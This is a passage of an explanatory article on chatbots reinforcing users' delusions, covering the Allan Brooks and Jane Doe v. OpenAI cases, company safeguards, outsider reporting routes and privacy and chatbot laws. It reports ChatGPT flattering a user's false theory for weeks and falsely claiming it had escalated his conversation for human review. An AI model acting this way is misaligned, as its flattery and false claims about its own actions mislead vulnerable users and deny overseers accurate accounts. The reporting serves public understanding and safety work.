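The more flexible criteria might catch some people whose delusions make them dangerous, since a person who thinks that a relative is poisoning them may never describe a plan. But a call to the police can end badly. Nolan recounts the death of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with a history of serious mental illness who came to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside ChatGPT. In April 2025 he told the chatbot that he would "spill blood" and intended to provoke the police into shooting him. ChatGPT seemed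 to encourage him at first and later urged him to seek help. His father, who knew far more about him than OpenAI could have, called the police the same day after an altercation, hoping that they would take him for a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead.

### Allan Brooks and the report that ChatGPT never filed

Most delusional spirals involve no threat to anyone. Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto with no history of mental illness, had one that began with a question about pi. In May 2025, after his eight-year-old son showed him a video about memorising 300 digits of the number, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain it in simple terms, according to the New York Times article that DT Next reprinted.

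Over the next three weeks he spent about 300 hours in the conversation. *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (Hill and Freedman, 2025) describes how he came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical theory that could break encryption and make levitation possible. He kept asking whether the theory was real, and ChatGPT kept assuring him that it was. His health, work and family life suffered. He concluded that the world's infrastructure was in danger, warned cybersecurity agencies, and became convinced that he was under surveillance.

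These messages went to outside experts who had the knowledge to recognise the delusion. But an agency that receives one odd warning from a stranger is looking for a security flaw and has little reason to ask about the sender's health. Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, broke the belief. Brooks had access to Gemini through his job, and when he described his discovery to it, it replied that the discovery was almost certainly not real. Gemini had an advantage over ChatGPT because it received the whole story at once, without weeks of earlier agreement in the conversation. A relative who hears the theory for the first time has the same advantage. But Gemini was not inherently better at rejecting delusions, and Brooks might have received a different answer if he had built the theory with Gemini and then consulted ChatGPT.

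Brooks then tried to report what had happened. ChatGPT could not send conversations to OpenAI for review, but it said it would "escalate this conversation internally" so that the company could review it at once, according to Nolan. When Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT falsely replied that the conversation had automatically set off a critical alert inside OpenAI's systems, Futurism reports. It later claimed, also falsely, that the conversation had been "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found these claims so convincing when he read the log that he asked the company whether it had added the function, and OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

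A false promise of this kind could do harm, because a user or a worried relative who believes that the company is already investigating may stop looking for help. Since 2025, it has also become harder for users to tell an invented warning from a real one, because ChatGPT can now truthfully say that a reviewer may look at the conversation and that a contact may hear about it. NPR's test suggests that the chatbot is still unreliable about its own safety features.

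Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support staff repeatedly, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts from the chat. According to Nolan, most of the replies were generic or irrelevant, with advice on changing ChatGPT's personalisation settings, and nobody passed the case to the team responsible for user safety. OpenAI said that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

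Adler wanted to know whether software could have raised the alarm, so he ran a set of classifiers on Brooks's conversation. OpenAI had developed them with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and made them public earlier in 2025. Each one checks a chatbot's message for a particular behaviour, such as agreeing with everything the user writes. Futurism reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* says these figures come from a sample of 200 messages. If Adler drew the sample at random, the percentages could be off by about five points, but both would still be large majorities.

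OpenAI had classifiers that would have flagged this conversation repeatedly, but Adler told Nolan that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". However, Adler tested only one conversation, which he already knew had gone wrong. If the classifiers also flagged half of the chats in which someone asks for encouragement before a job interview, they would be useless for deciding whom to worry about.

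The classifiers might still help OpenAI decide when to intervene in a conversation, because they measure what the chatbot does rather than the user's state of mind. If ChatGPT has agreed with nearly everything for 200 messages, OpenAI could switch the conversation to a more sceptical model or suggest a new chat without concluding that the user is ill. A false alarm would then do the user very little harm. Adler recommends nudging people to end long sessions and start new ones, partly because OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. He also wants companies to staff their support teams properly and to stop chatbots from misleading users about what the chatbots can do.

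Brooks has since spoken widely about his experience. CBS News interviewed a man named Nicholls, who had been persuaded by ChatGPT that he had discovered a new way of training AI. Nicholls spent six months and a lot of money on the idea, often sleeping from two until six in the morning, before he learned about Brooks from a television report. James had read about the same case in a newspaper, so Brooks's story has reached at least two strangers in a similar state, although OpenAI never escalated the reports Brooks himself had made.

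### How other companies' policies compare

Anthropic, Google, Character.AI and Meta have described their own safeguards. The companies revise these safeguards often, so the last column gives the date of each description.

| Company | What it detects | Who reviews it | Who is told | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Suicide risk in adults; acute distress in teenagers; threats to other people | Software, then trained staff | A chosen contact; a linked parent; the police | 2025–2026 |
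| Anthropic | Talk of suicide or self-harm; Claude should also respond to mood shifts and grandiose ideas | Software, for the helpline banner | The user, who sees the banner | August and December 2025 |
| Google | Questions about suicide or self-harm | Software, for the crisis message; staff read some chats to improve Gemini | The user, who sees crisis lines | 2025 |
| Character.AI | Phrases about suicide or self-harm | Software, for the pop-up | The user, who sees a helpline | 2024 |
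| Meta | Teenagers' attempts to discuss suicide or self-harm with its AI (planned) | Not specified | A parent who supervises the account (planned) | February 2026 |

OpenAI is the only company in the table that can alert someone an adult user has chosen. Character.AI introduced a weekly email for parents before it barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025. The email listed which characters a teenager talked to and for how long, but not what they wrote, so a parent could have noticed long hours but learned little about any single conversation.

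Anthropic comes closest to addressing delusions directly. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour, told The New York Times in 2025 that the company was training Claude to treat users' theories critically and to express concern about mood shifts or grandiose thoughts. She added, in the passage quoted by Longreads, that a chatbot deep in a long conversation can have trouble recognising that the conversation has become absurd. A Google spokesman responded to the same article by pointing to a page warning that chatbots sometimes favour plausible text over accuracy. Claude expresses the concern Askell described within the chat, so it reaches only the user, who may be the person least able to act on it.

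404 Media reported in April 2026 that researchers at City University of New York and King's College London had tested five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI using an invented user who showed signs of delusion. The models, all now old, differed in how much risk they posed. The study examined what the models wrote and did not test whether any company would have noticed the user.

### Why the triggers are so narrow

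OpenAI gives two main reasons for restraint: privacy and the user's right to choose. O'Leary wrote that the company has to protect "the vast majority of people who use our tools responsibly", and every wider trigger means employees read more private conversations. In OpenAI's announcement of Trusted Contact, Arthur Evans, the head of the American Psychological Association, praised it for helping people name someone in advance while preserving their autonomy. OpenAI also wants ChatGPT to respond to danger without overreacting in ordinary conversations.

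None of this explains why delusions in particular are missing, and the number of cases can't be the whole reason. OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide with ChatGPT, roughly twice as many as show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Trusted Contact is also optional, so its reviewers need to assess only the users who have enrolled.

The better argument for leaving delusions out is that they are harder to confirm and act on. A reviewer who reads a suicidal message can often tell what it means, and OpenAI can give the contact a direct question to ask. A reviewer who reads that someone has received a message from God may be looking at a delusion, fiction or ordinary religious belief. Because delusions are rare, many such alerts would be wrong, and the company could mistakenly tell a user's mother that her son may be delusional. It would also have to advise her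 on what to say, and arguing with someone about a delusion often does not work.

An optional alert would partly answer this objection. A user who has been manic before could ask ChatGPT to alert a named friend if signs of mania return, accepting the risk of a false alarm. The alert would not help people like Brooks, who had no history of mental illness and no reason to sign up.

Critics also object that outsiders cannot check how well the present system works. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* complained in spring 2026 that OpenAI had revealed little about how it detects potential violence. In a discussion of OpenAI's estimates, Santa Clara University cites Adler's warning that companies tend to publish findings that make them look in control of their products' effects on mental health. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report for early 2027, with anonymised examples and data from the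 second half of 2026. The company announced it as a report on violence prevention, so it may not show how often OpenAI's systems detect delusions or what happens to users when they do.

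## What happens when an outsider reports a concern

Someone who is worried about another person's chatbot use can write to the chatbot company, report the person's posts to a social platform, or call the police or a psychiatric service. Chatbot companies check whether their rules were broken, platforms look for a risk of suicide, and emergency services look for immediate danger. A person who has stopped sleeping to finish a theory of everything may not meet any of these criteria.

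### Writing to the chatbot company

In June 2025 Futurism asked OpenAI what people should do if a loved one had a breakdown after using ChatGPT, and the company had no answer. Trusted Contact, which came a year later, lets OpenAI warn a friend or relative but doesn't let them report concerns to OpenAI. Outsiders can still email the company or report a conversation the user has made public. But relatives often have no conversation to show, and holding a false belief doesn't break a chatbot company's rules.

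The best-documented report by an outsider came from a woman who says her former boyfriend was stalking her. She sued OpenAI in San Francisco in April 2026 as Jane Doe. The events below are allegations from her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026). She did not have the man's chat logs when she filed it, and relied on emails he copied her on, documents he sent her and what she saw of his behaviour.

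The man, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur, became convinced after months of heavy ChatGPT use that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. The chatbot told him powerful people were watching him. In July 2025 Doe urged him to stop relying on it and to see a mental health professional. He replied that ChatGPT scored him "a level 10 in sanity" and that he had never met anyone qualified to judge his work. He also had ChatGPT write dozens of reports rating Doe's character in the style of a psychological test, and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues.

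| Date | What Doe and her lawyers allege |
|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | OpenAI closes his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and rejects his appeal |
| 29 August 2025 | OpenAI restores the account and apologises to him |
| About 31 August 2025 | He sends OpenAI's safety team a link to a report on Doe and writes that he is working on 215 scientific papers; staff treat his emails as a login problem |
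| 13 November 2025 | Doe reports him to OpenAI |
| 14 November 2025 | OpenAI's support staff reply, and she hears nothing more |
| 15 November 2025 to 6 January 2026 | He leaves threatening voicemails and texts her, "Who is going to kill you?" |
| January 2026 | Police arrest him on four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon |
| 8 April 2026 | A criminal court orders his release, and Doe's lawyers contact OpenAI's lawyers |
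| 9 April 2026 | Doe sues |

Few outsiders could send a better report than Doe's. She forwarded one of the man's own emails to OpenAI's safety and support addresses, with his name and email address. She described the official-looking reports about her and explained that such documents were confirming his distorted beliefs. She asked for a permanent ban and offered more evidence. The reply, signed only "Jomar", called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and said OpenAI was reviewing it. According to her lawyers, the man's account stayed open for almost five more months.

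Her lawyers list three signals that OpenAI had received by then, but only one was a warning from an outsider. The others were the company's own weapons flag and the man's emails.

OpenAI told reporters that it was reviewing the complaint and had suspended the accounts (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026). It said it suspended them on 8 April, when it was "first informed of the situation" (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). This statement is hard to reconcile with the reply of 14 November, unless "the situation" meant the man's release from custody. Doe's lawyers say that on 9 April OpenAI promised to suspend the account.

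Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a separate lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The argument that it could not have known would be weaker against Doe, who had told the company whom the man was harassing and how, although she did not predict a bomb threat in her report.

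### What the reviewer may have seen

The most damaging allegation concerns the decision to restore the account in August. Doe's lawyers write that when an employee reviewed the account, it contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". However, Doe knows these titles from a screenshot that the man sent her on about 25 September, nearly four weeks after the review, so the conversations may not have existed when the employee looked.

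The second title may also be less sinister than it sounds. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who read the exhibits, guesses in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) that it refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women deprives fetuses of oxygen. The weapons flag could have been a false alarm set off by pages of writing about suffocation and airways. In that case, the reviewer may have been right that the man was not building a weapon, and had no reason to ask whether he was unwell or harassing someone. Doe raised those questions in the November report. The chat logs could show whether this reading is correct.

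Doe asked the court for those logs. She also wanted OpenAI to keep the man off ChatGPT, tell her if he tried to return, and warn the police and anyone else he might be targeting. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) states that OpenAI had agreed only to suspend his account and take some steps to stop him from opening new ones. In *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her*, Harrison Dupré reports that one of Doe's lawyers told the San Francisco Standard that the man had threatened her again since his release.

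On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April. OpenAI's lawyers had objected that barring someone from ChatGPT for every purpose could violate free speech. They cited a 2017 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. Volokh shared the concern, partly because the man was not a party to the case and the court did not hear from him. But he pointed out that OpenAI could lawfully have cut the man off on its own. A company can therefore act on an outsider's report much more easily than a court can.

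The April order did not decide whether OpenAI had been negligent. Courts may take a long time to settle what a chatbot company owes to people who warn it. In July, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that a San Francisco judge was planning for about two dozen lawsuits over harm linked to ChatGPT. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years.

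### Why a parent's report would be harder to act on

Doe was reporting conduct that OpenAI's rules prohibited, including harassment and profiling people without their consent. Harrison Dupré writes that Futurism had identified at least ten cases of this kind, in which a chatbot fed a user's fixation on another person, with results including stalking and domestic abuse. But a father who writes that his son believes he is a prophet is not reporting a broken rule. OpenAI could ban the son, but he might then switch to another chatbot.

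A company also has to consider that the report may be false. An abusive partner could try to get someone's account closed, or to find out what they wrote. In Doe's case, the man had already sent OpenAI documents accusing her of abuse. Staff could have checked her claims against his account, which contained the reports about her. They have no similar way to check a mother's statement that her son has not slept for four days. Even when a company acts, confidentiality rules may limit what it tells the person who reported the concern.

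Other people have complained about how OpenAI handled warnings. Allan Brooks received mostly generic replies when he reported his own spiral. Tech Observer reports that Paul Hebert, founder of the AI Recovery Collective, sued in May 2026, alleging that OpenAI did not respond to four suicide notifications in 2025. Both cases concern harm to the user who complained, so neither shows how OpenAI treats a relative. They show that warnings can go unanswered, but they don't show how often, because people whose reports led to quick action have little reason to sue or contact a journalist.

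### Reporting a post to a social platform

Reddit, Meta and X all accept reports that a user may be at risk of suicide or self-harm. On Reddit, any logged-in user can flag another, who then gets an automated private message with details of crisis services. The message says that another user is worried but doesn't identify that user. Meta's reviewers assess reported posts on Facebook and Instagram. They may show the person support resources, and they may contact the emergency services if the danger seems immediate. X may send the person information about where to get help.

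None of the three has a standard reporting category for a delusion without self-harm. A worried viewer could have reported Stein-Erik Soelberg's Instagram videos under self-harm or violence, but a reviewer who saw only one video might have seen no sign of either. Reporting such a video as spam or false information might get it removed without anyone checking on the person who made it. Removal could also keep later viewers from seeing the warning signs.

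People have also used Reddit's crisis message to harass others. Reddit introduced it in 2020 with Crisis Text Line, a counselling service, and some users began sending it to people they were arguing with, as an anonymous way to imply that an opponent is mentally ill or should die. Reddit has since added a link to the message for reporting misuse, and users can opt out of receiving it. A false report takes a few seconds to make, and the sender may face no consequences.

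This misuse makes the message less effective for people who need it. Someone who has received it after three political arguments will probably ignore it the fourth time. Someone who believes, like Geoff Lewis, that a hidden system is targeting them could take an anonymous note of concern as proof. A direct message from someone they know isn't anonymous, but they may still reject it.

### Calling the police or a psychiatric service

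In a welfare check, police officers visit someone at a caller's request to see whether that person is safe. The caller doesn't have to be a relative but does need to know where the person is, so a stranger on a forum often can't request one. Officers can knock and talk to the person, but in the United States they generally can't enter a home without a warrant or consent unless they reasonably believe that someone inside is seriously hurt or about to be. Someone who calmly describes a delusion at the door, such as having solved physics, can usually send them away.

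The visit can also be dangerous. Officers shot and killed Alex Taylor after his father called them. About one in five people whom US police shot and killed from 2015 to 2024 had a known mental illness, according to a Washington Post database. Most welfare checks end without violence, and the risk of a single check can't be calculated from this figure because nobody keeps a full national count of them. Still, the danger is a good reason to tell the dispatcher that the problem is psychiatric, mention any weapons, and ask for officers with crisis training.

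In the US, people who are worried about someone else can also call 988, the national crisis line. Its counsellors can advise the caller and, in some areas, arrange a visit from a mobile team of mental health workers. The federal agency that oversees the line has said that under 2% of calls end with an emergency dispatch. Many states also have clinics for first episodes of psychosis that accept referrals from families. These clinics suit a spiral that has lasted for weeks better than a police visit does, but the person usually has to agree to attend.

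A false belief alone is not enough for someone to be treated without consent. In California, the police and certain clinicians can hold someone for up to 72 hours if a mental disorder makes them a danger to themselves or others, or unable to meet basic needs such as food and shelter. England and Wales have one of the few procedures that require anyone to answer a worried relative. The law there has long given a patient's nearest relative the right to ask the local authority to consider an assessment, and to receive written reasons if it decides not to seek admission.

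The legal thresholds protect people who are merely eccentric, but they can leave a family waiting for things to get worse. Futurism's June 2025 article describes a man who became convinced that he had created a sentient AI. He stopped sleeping and lost his job. His wife and a friend decided to take him to hospital and went out to buy petrol for the drive. When they returned, he appeared to be about to kill himself. They called the emergency services, and the hospital admitted him against his will.

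Even a successful referral may have only a temporary effect. In Doe's case, the police arrested the man, and a court found him unfit to stand trial and ordered him into a mental health facility. Less than three months after the arrest, he was free and no longer faced charges. According to Edelson PC, he was released because the state had taken too long to transfer him from jail to the facility, not because he had recovered.

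### Places that record a report but cannot step in

Some organisations collect accounts of harm but cannot contact the user. The OECD, an international body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. The summary in its entry on Doe's lawsuit, *OpenAI Sued for ChatGPT's Role in Stalking and Harassment* (2026), is labelled as AI-generated. It refers to "repeated warnings", although Doe's complaint describes only one from her. Researchers who count warnings from such summaries will get the wrong number. The AI Incident Database, a separate public archive, relies mainly on published reports, so a case that stays within a family is unlikely to appear in it.

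Regulators can act against a company, but they rarely help the person in the complaint. The US Federal Trade Commission accepts complaints from anyone, but it does not resolve individual cases or send anyone to check on the person. WIRED obtained about 200 complaints to the agency that mentioned ChatGPT, and reported in October 2025 that one came from a mother in Salt Lake City. She had called in March 2025 about her son, who she said was having a delusional breakdown. She said that ChatGPT was advising him not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous.

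State attorneys general can sue chatbot companies. Eight of them filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Many of the claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta. Such lawsuits may change how a chatbot works for everyone, but they take too long to help a family that needs help this week.

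Support groups such as the Human Line Project have no power over a company or a hospital. But they can put a relative in touch with people who have had the same experience and know which calls to companies and hospitals got results. The Human Line Project also passed on the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, making it one of the few groups through which relatives' reports have become research data.

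## Privacy, consent and the law

An alert about someone's state of mind passes on information they may never have meant to share. In 2014 a British charity offered to email Twitter users about signs of distress in other people's tweets. People objected strongly, and the charity suspended the service after nine days. Since then, lawmakers in several US states and in China have required chatbot companies to watch for suicidal users, but their rules do not require alerts about delusions alone.

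### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, which runs a helpline in the UK and Ireland for people in distress, launched Samaritans Radar on 29 October 2014. The app worked as follows:

1. A Twitter user signed up and gave the app access to their account.
2. The app scanned the public tweets of everyone that user followed, looking for phrases such as "help me" or "hate myself".
3. When it found one, it emailed the subscriber about the tweet and suggested how to respond.

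Radar did not notify the person who had posted the tweet. Responsible Data (2016) reports that the charity's website assured subscribers that the people they followed would not be told about their sign-up. Samaritans argued that subscribers could already see the tweets, and that Radar only gave them "a second chance to see a call for help".

Friends do miss such messages, but a subscriber did not have to be a friend. A petition quoted in BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* warned that stalkers and bullies could use the alerts to choose when to target someone. Other users mocked the false alarms. Some feared that people would censor their tweets, making Twitter a worse place to look for support, as Samaritans later acknowledged. According to ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash*, people could opt out by sending the charity a direct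 message. But only those who had heard of Radar would know to do this.

Samaritans had taken legal advice and concluded that Radar complied with the UK's Data Protection Act, according to Civil Society's *Samaritans pulls controversial Twitter Radar app*. The charity argued that it was not legally responsible for the data and that, even if it was, an exemption for protecting someone's life would probably apply. A critic answered in Information Rights and Wrongs' *So farewell then #samaritansradar…* (2014) that Radar did much more than search public tweets, because it monitored people, picked out worrying tweets and sent them to someone else without the author's knowledge. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, concluded in 2015 that Radar had risked causing distress and was unlikely to have complied with the Act.

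Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, apologised a week later and closed it permanently the following March. Samaritans' chief executive, Catherine Johnstone, told Civil Society that Radar "was not the right online tool". Radar ran too briefly to show whether its emails prompted more friends to help or more bullies to attack.

### Facebook's suicide detection

After critics objected to Radar, Facebook began using software to look for suicidal posts and live videos. *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) reported that Facebook's detection efforts had led to more than 100 wellness checks by first responders in a month. Facebook's staff reviewed what the software found and could send the user details of support services or call the authorities. By November 2018 the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review, though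 some of those people may have been in no danger.

Facebook did not offer its suicide-prevention tool in the European Union. Fortune (2017) reported that the company cited "sensitivities" but declined to discuss them, and it would not confirm the reason to VICE News either. domain-b's *European data laws bar use of Facebook's suicide-prevention tool* (2017) attributed the decision to European rules against processing sensitive personal data without explicit permission. This is probably right, because although the EU's current data law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect only in May 2018, the law it replaced also restricted the use of health data.

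In November 2020 Facebook introduced part of the system in the EU, using software to find posts that probably broke its rules on suicide and self-harm and make them less visible (Facebook, 2020). A judgement that a post breaks the rules is easier to defend than a judgement that its author is suicidal, although the software may look for the same words in both cases. In a note added in 2021 to *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018), Facebook made a similar distinction, saying that the algorithms identify content and "are not intended to diagnose or treat" any condition.

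### Who agreed to what

People who tweet that they feel awful are talking to whoever happens to be reading. They have not asked anyone to monitor their health, even though their tweets are public, as Radar's defenders pointed out. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's principle of "contextual integrity", sharing information is acceptable when it follows the norms of the setting in which the person disclosed it. A woman who reads her brother's posts and worries about him is behaving like any other reader. If she signs up for a service that scores all his posts for signs of psychosis, he has good reason to object, even though she could have read them all herself.

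Trusted Contact avoids much of this problem because users choose the contact in advance and the alert contains no transcript. Psychiatric advance directives are similar in that people state, while well, how they want to be treated if they become ill. These directives are hard to apply when someone changes their mind once ill, though some legal systems make certain directives binding even then. OpenAI lets users remove their contact at any time, so a user who comes to believe that the contact is part of a plot can cancel the arrangement when it would be most useful.

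An alert can also put someone in danger if it goes to an abusive relative. A teenager might tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts caused by a parent's abuse, and the company might then alert that parent. A reviewer who has only the chat can't tell whether "My husband reads my messages and tracks my car" is a persecutory delusion or an accurate account of a controlling marriage. To guard against abuse, US health-privacy rules let doctors refuse to recognize someone as a patient's representative if they reasonably believe that person is abusing the patient. Letting users pick their own contact also helps, though abusive partners could pressure users into choosing them.

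### Chats that users exposed by mistake

In 2025 many people found that strangers could read conversations they had thought were private. When ChatGPT users created a link to share a chat, they could tick a box to make it "discoverable", and smaller text explained that it could then appear in web searches. In late July, *Fast Company* reported that Google's results included nearly 4,500 shared chats, some about mental health and other intimate matters. OpenAI removed the option within days and worked with search engines to take the pages down.

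Meta's AI app, launched that April, had a public feed called Discover. Chats were private unless the user pressed a button to share and then another to post. But in June journalists found medical questions, legal troubles and home addresses in the feed, sometimes linked to the user's real name. Meta then added a clearer warning.

Users of both products had pressed a button, so the companies could argue that they had consented. But someone who creates a link for one friend hasn't necessarily agreed to be found by an employer, and many people posting to Meta's feed clearly did not realise it was public. These pages gave journalists and researchers a rare view of ordinary conversations, and The Wall Street Journal found delusional exchanges in some of the transcripts. A reader who recognises a neighbour in such a chat can privately tell them that it is visible. Passing it to the neighbour's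 family is harder to justify unless someone seems to be in danger.

### What European data law permits

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using any personal data, and must also meet one of a short list of conditions if the data concern health. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that the extra protection also covers data from which someone could infer sensitive information. So if software labels an account "possible mania", the label is probably health data, even if the user never mentioned an illness.

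Four of the conditions could matter for detecting delusions:

| Condition | What it requires | Would it cover a delusional spiral? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | The user agrees to a specific use and can withdraw | Yes, if the user signed up beforehand |
| Vital interests | A life is at stake, and the person is physically or legally unable to consent | Rarely |
| Data the user has clearly made public | The user deliberately showed it to everyone | Perhaps for public posts, not for private chats |
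| Substantial public interest | A specific EU or national law allows the use | Depends on the country |

The usual example of the vital-interests condition is an unconscious patient, who cannot consent. Someone who calmly explains that they have solved physics can still give or refuse consent, and a false belief does not by itself remove their legal capacity. The condition might apply once the person is close to death and unable to reason, but it would be hard to use two months earlier, when an alert might do more good. The UK, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has a broader public-interest condition for safeguarding adults who are at risk and cannot protect themselves.

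The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal activity, so a man who reads his friend's posts and phones the friend's wife needs no legal basis. Relatives and friends are therefore much freer to act than companies, although they have far less information. They could lose this exemption by posting their suspicions online for anyone to read.

### The gap in US privacy law

The main US health-privacy law, HIPAA, covers insurers, most healthcare providers and the firms that handle data for them. It generally doesn't cover a company that offers a chatbot directly to the public. If a man tells his therapist that God speaks to him through his phone, HIPAA protects the therapist's record of it, but not the same sentence when he types it into ChatGPT.

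Other laws fill part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their privacy promises, and in 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million over claims that it had shared users' health data with advertisers. Washington State requires consent for many uses of health data outside HIPAA, including data that a company infers. Utah bars companies that run mental-health chatbots from selling or sharing what users type, according to *State Laws on AI Therapy and Mental-Health Chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by an app maker.

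None of this generally stops a US chatbot company from scanning conversations for signs of delusion. But Illinois forbids licensed therapists from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states" in their clients, Moen reports. Legislators there were worried about software replacing a clinician's judgement. New York requires companion chatbot operators to detect suicidal thoughts, because its legislators were worried about users who have no clinician.

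### What the chatbot laws require

Congress had passed no law on AI therapy or companion chatbots by 25 October 2026. Moen counted twelve state laws on companion chatbots across eleven states. The table compares five state laws with China's national rules.

| Law | In force | What triggers action | Who hears about it | Is a delusion alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The user | No |
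| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The user | No |
| China, Interim Measures | 15 July 2026 | A clear threat to life or health, or a major financial loss | A guardian or emergency contact | No |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Suicidal or self-harming thoughts or intent | The user | No |
| Washington, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including eating disorders | The user | No |
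| California, SB 1119 | Signed 10 September 2026 | A minor's self-harm, or a credible threat of it | A parent | No |

In most of these states, the company's duty is to show the user a crisis line. *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (Orrick, 2026) describes this duty in New York's law, and *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes similar duties in California, Oregon and Washington. Oregon also requires "additional intervention" for someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after seeing the crisis line. Gluck points out that the law doesn't define the term, so companies can't be sure whether they must do more than offer resources. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend their crisis rules to users who may harm other people, according to *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (MultiState, 2026).

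State laws also differ in which chatbots they cover. California's definition covers a system that can meet a user's "social needs" and sustain a relationship, which could include a general assistant. Oregon's is narrower, requiring that the system simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue. A conversation like Allan Brooks's, which began with a question about pi, might therefore fall under California's law but not Oregon's.

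From July 2027, companies in California must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This will give researchers a regular count, which they do not have now. But the count will not show how many referrals were false alarms or whether anyone called a crisis line, and it will leave out people whose delusions involve no talk of suicide.

California's newer law, SB 1119, goes further by involving a parent. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that chatbot operators could face legal liability for failing to act, and that OpenAI supported the bill. According to a California Senate press release, the trigger is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, or knowledge that the child has already self-harmed. New York passed another law for minors in October 2026. *New York's governor signs youth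 AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) reports that it bars chatbots from pretending to be human or encouraging self-harm, among twelve categories of unsafe features.

In April 2026, California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered a bill on companion chatbots. Its analysis, *AB 1988* (2026), cited cases of delusion and described a feedback loop that strengthens "maladaptive beliefs". California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) explains that the bill would require a pause after two "credible crisis expressions" within 72 hours, together with a referral to the 988 crisis line. But someone delighted with a supposed great discovery may never express a crisis, and so may never trigger the pause.

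### China's emergency contacts

China has gone furthest in requiring companies to notify someone other than the user. The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published draft rules on 27 December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. If a user explicitly spoke of suicide or self-harm, the draft would have required a human employee to take over the conversation and the company to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the legal scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger suddenly appearing in a chat the user thought was private could make things worse.

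The final rules, issued on 10 April 2026, dropped the human takeover but kept the alert. They also widened the alert, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text. The draft required only minors and elderly people to name a guardian or emergency contact at registration, but the final rules direct companies to ask users in general for these details. Companies must now alert the contact about a major financial loss as well as a clear threat to life or health.

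The financial trigger could cover some delusions that US laws would not, such as when a user is spending their savings on an imaginary invention. For "extreme emotional swings" that do not meet these triggers, the chatbot only has to calm the user and encourage them to seek help. The rules make no exception for an abusive guardian. They also exclude work assistants, question-answering tools and research tools that do not involve continuing emotional interaction, so they might not cover a delusion that develops from a physics project.

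Two other provisions address the causes of a spiral more directly. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists a ban on "excessively catering to users" in ways that create dependency and damage their real relationships. Companies must also accept complaints and reports from the public, set a deadline for replying and report the result. A worried parent would then be entitled to an answer, whereas Jane Doe says she got only an initial acknowledgement from OpenAI. The maximum fine, even when someone has been harmed, is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is small for a large company.

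### The attorneys general's letter

On 10 December 2025, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) announced a letter to the companies behind the main chatbots. The 13 recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character.AI, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple among companies warned by 42 Attorneys General*. The attorneys general expressed concern about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", which refers to what chatbots write, not what users believe.

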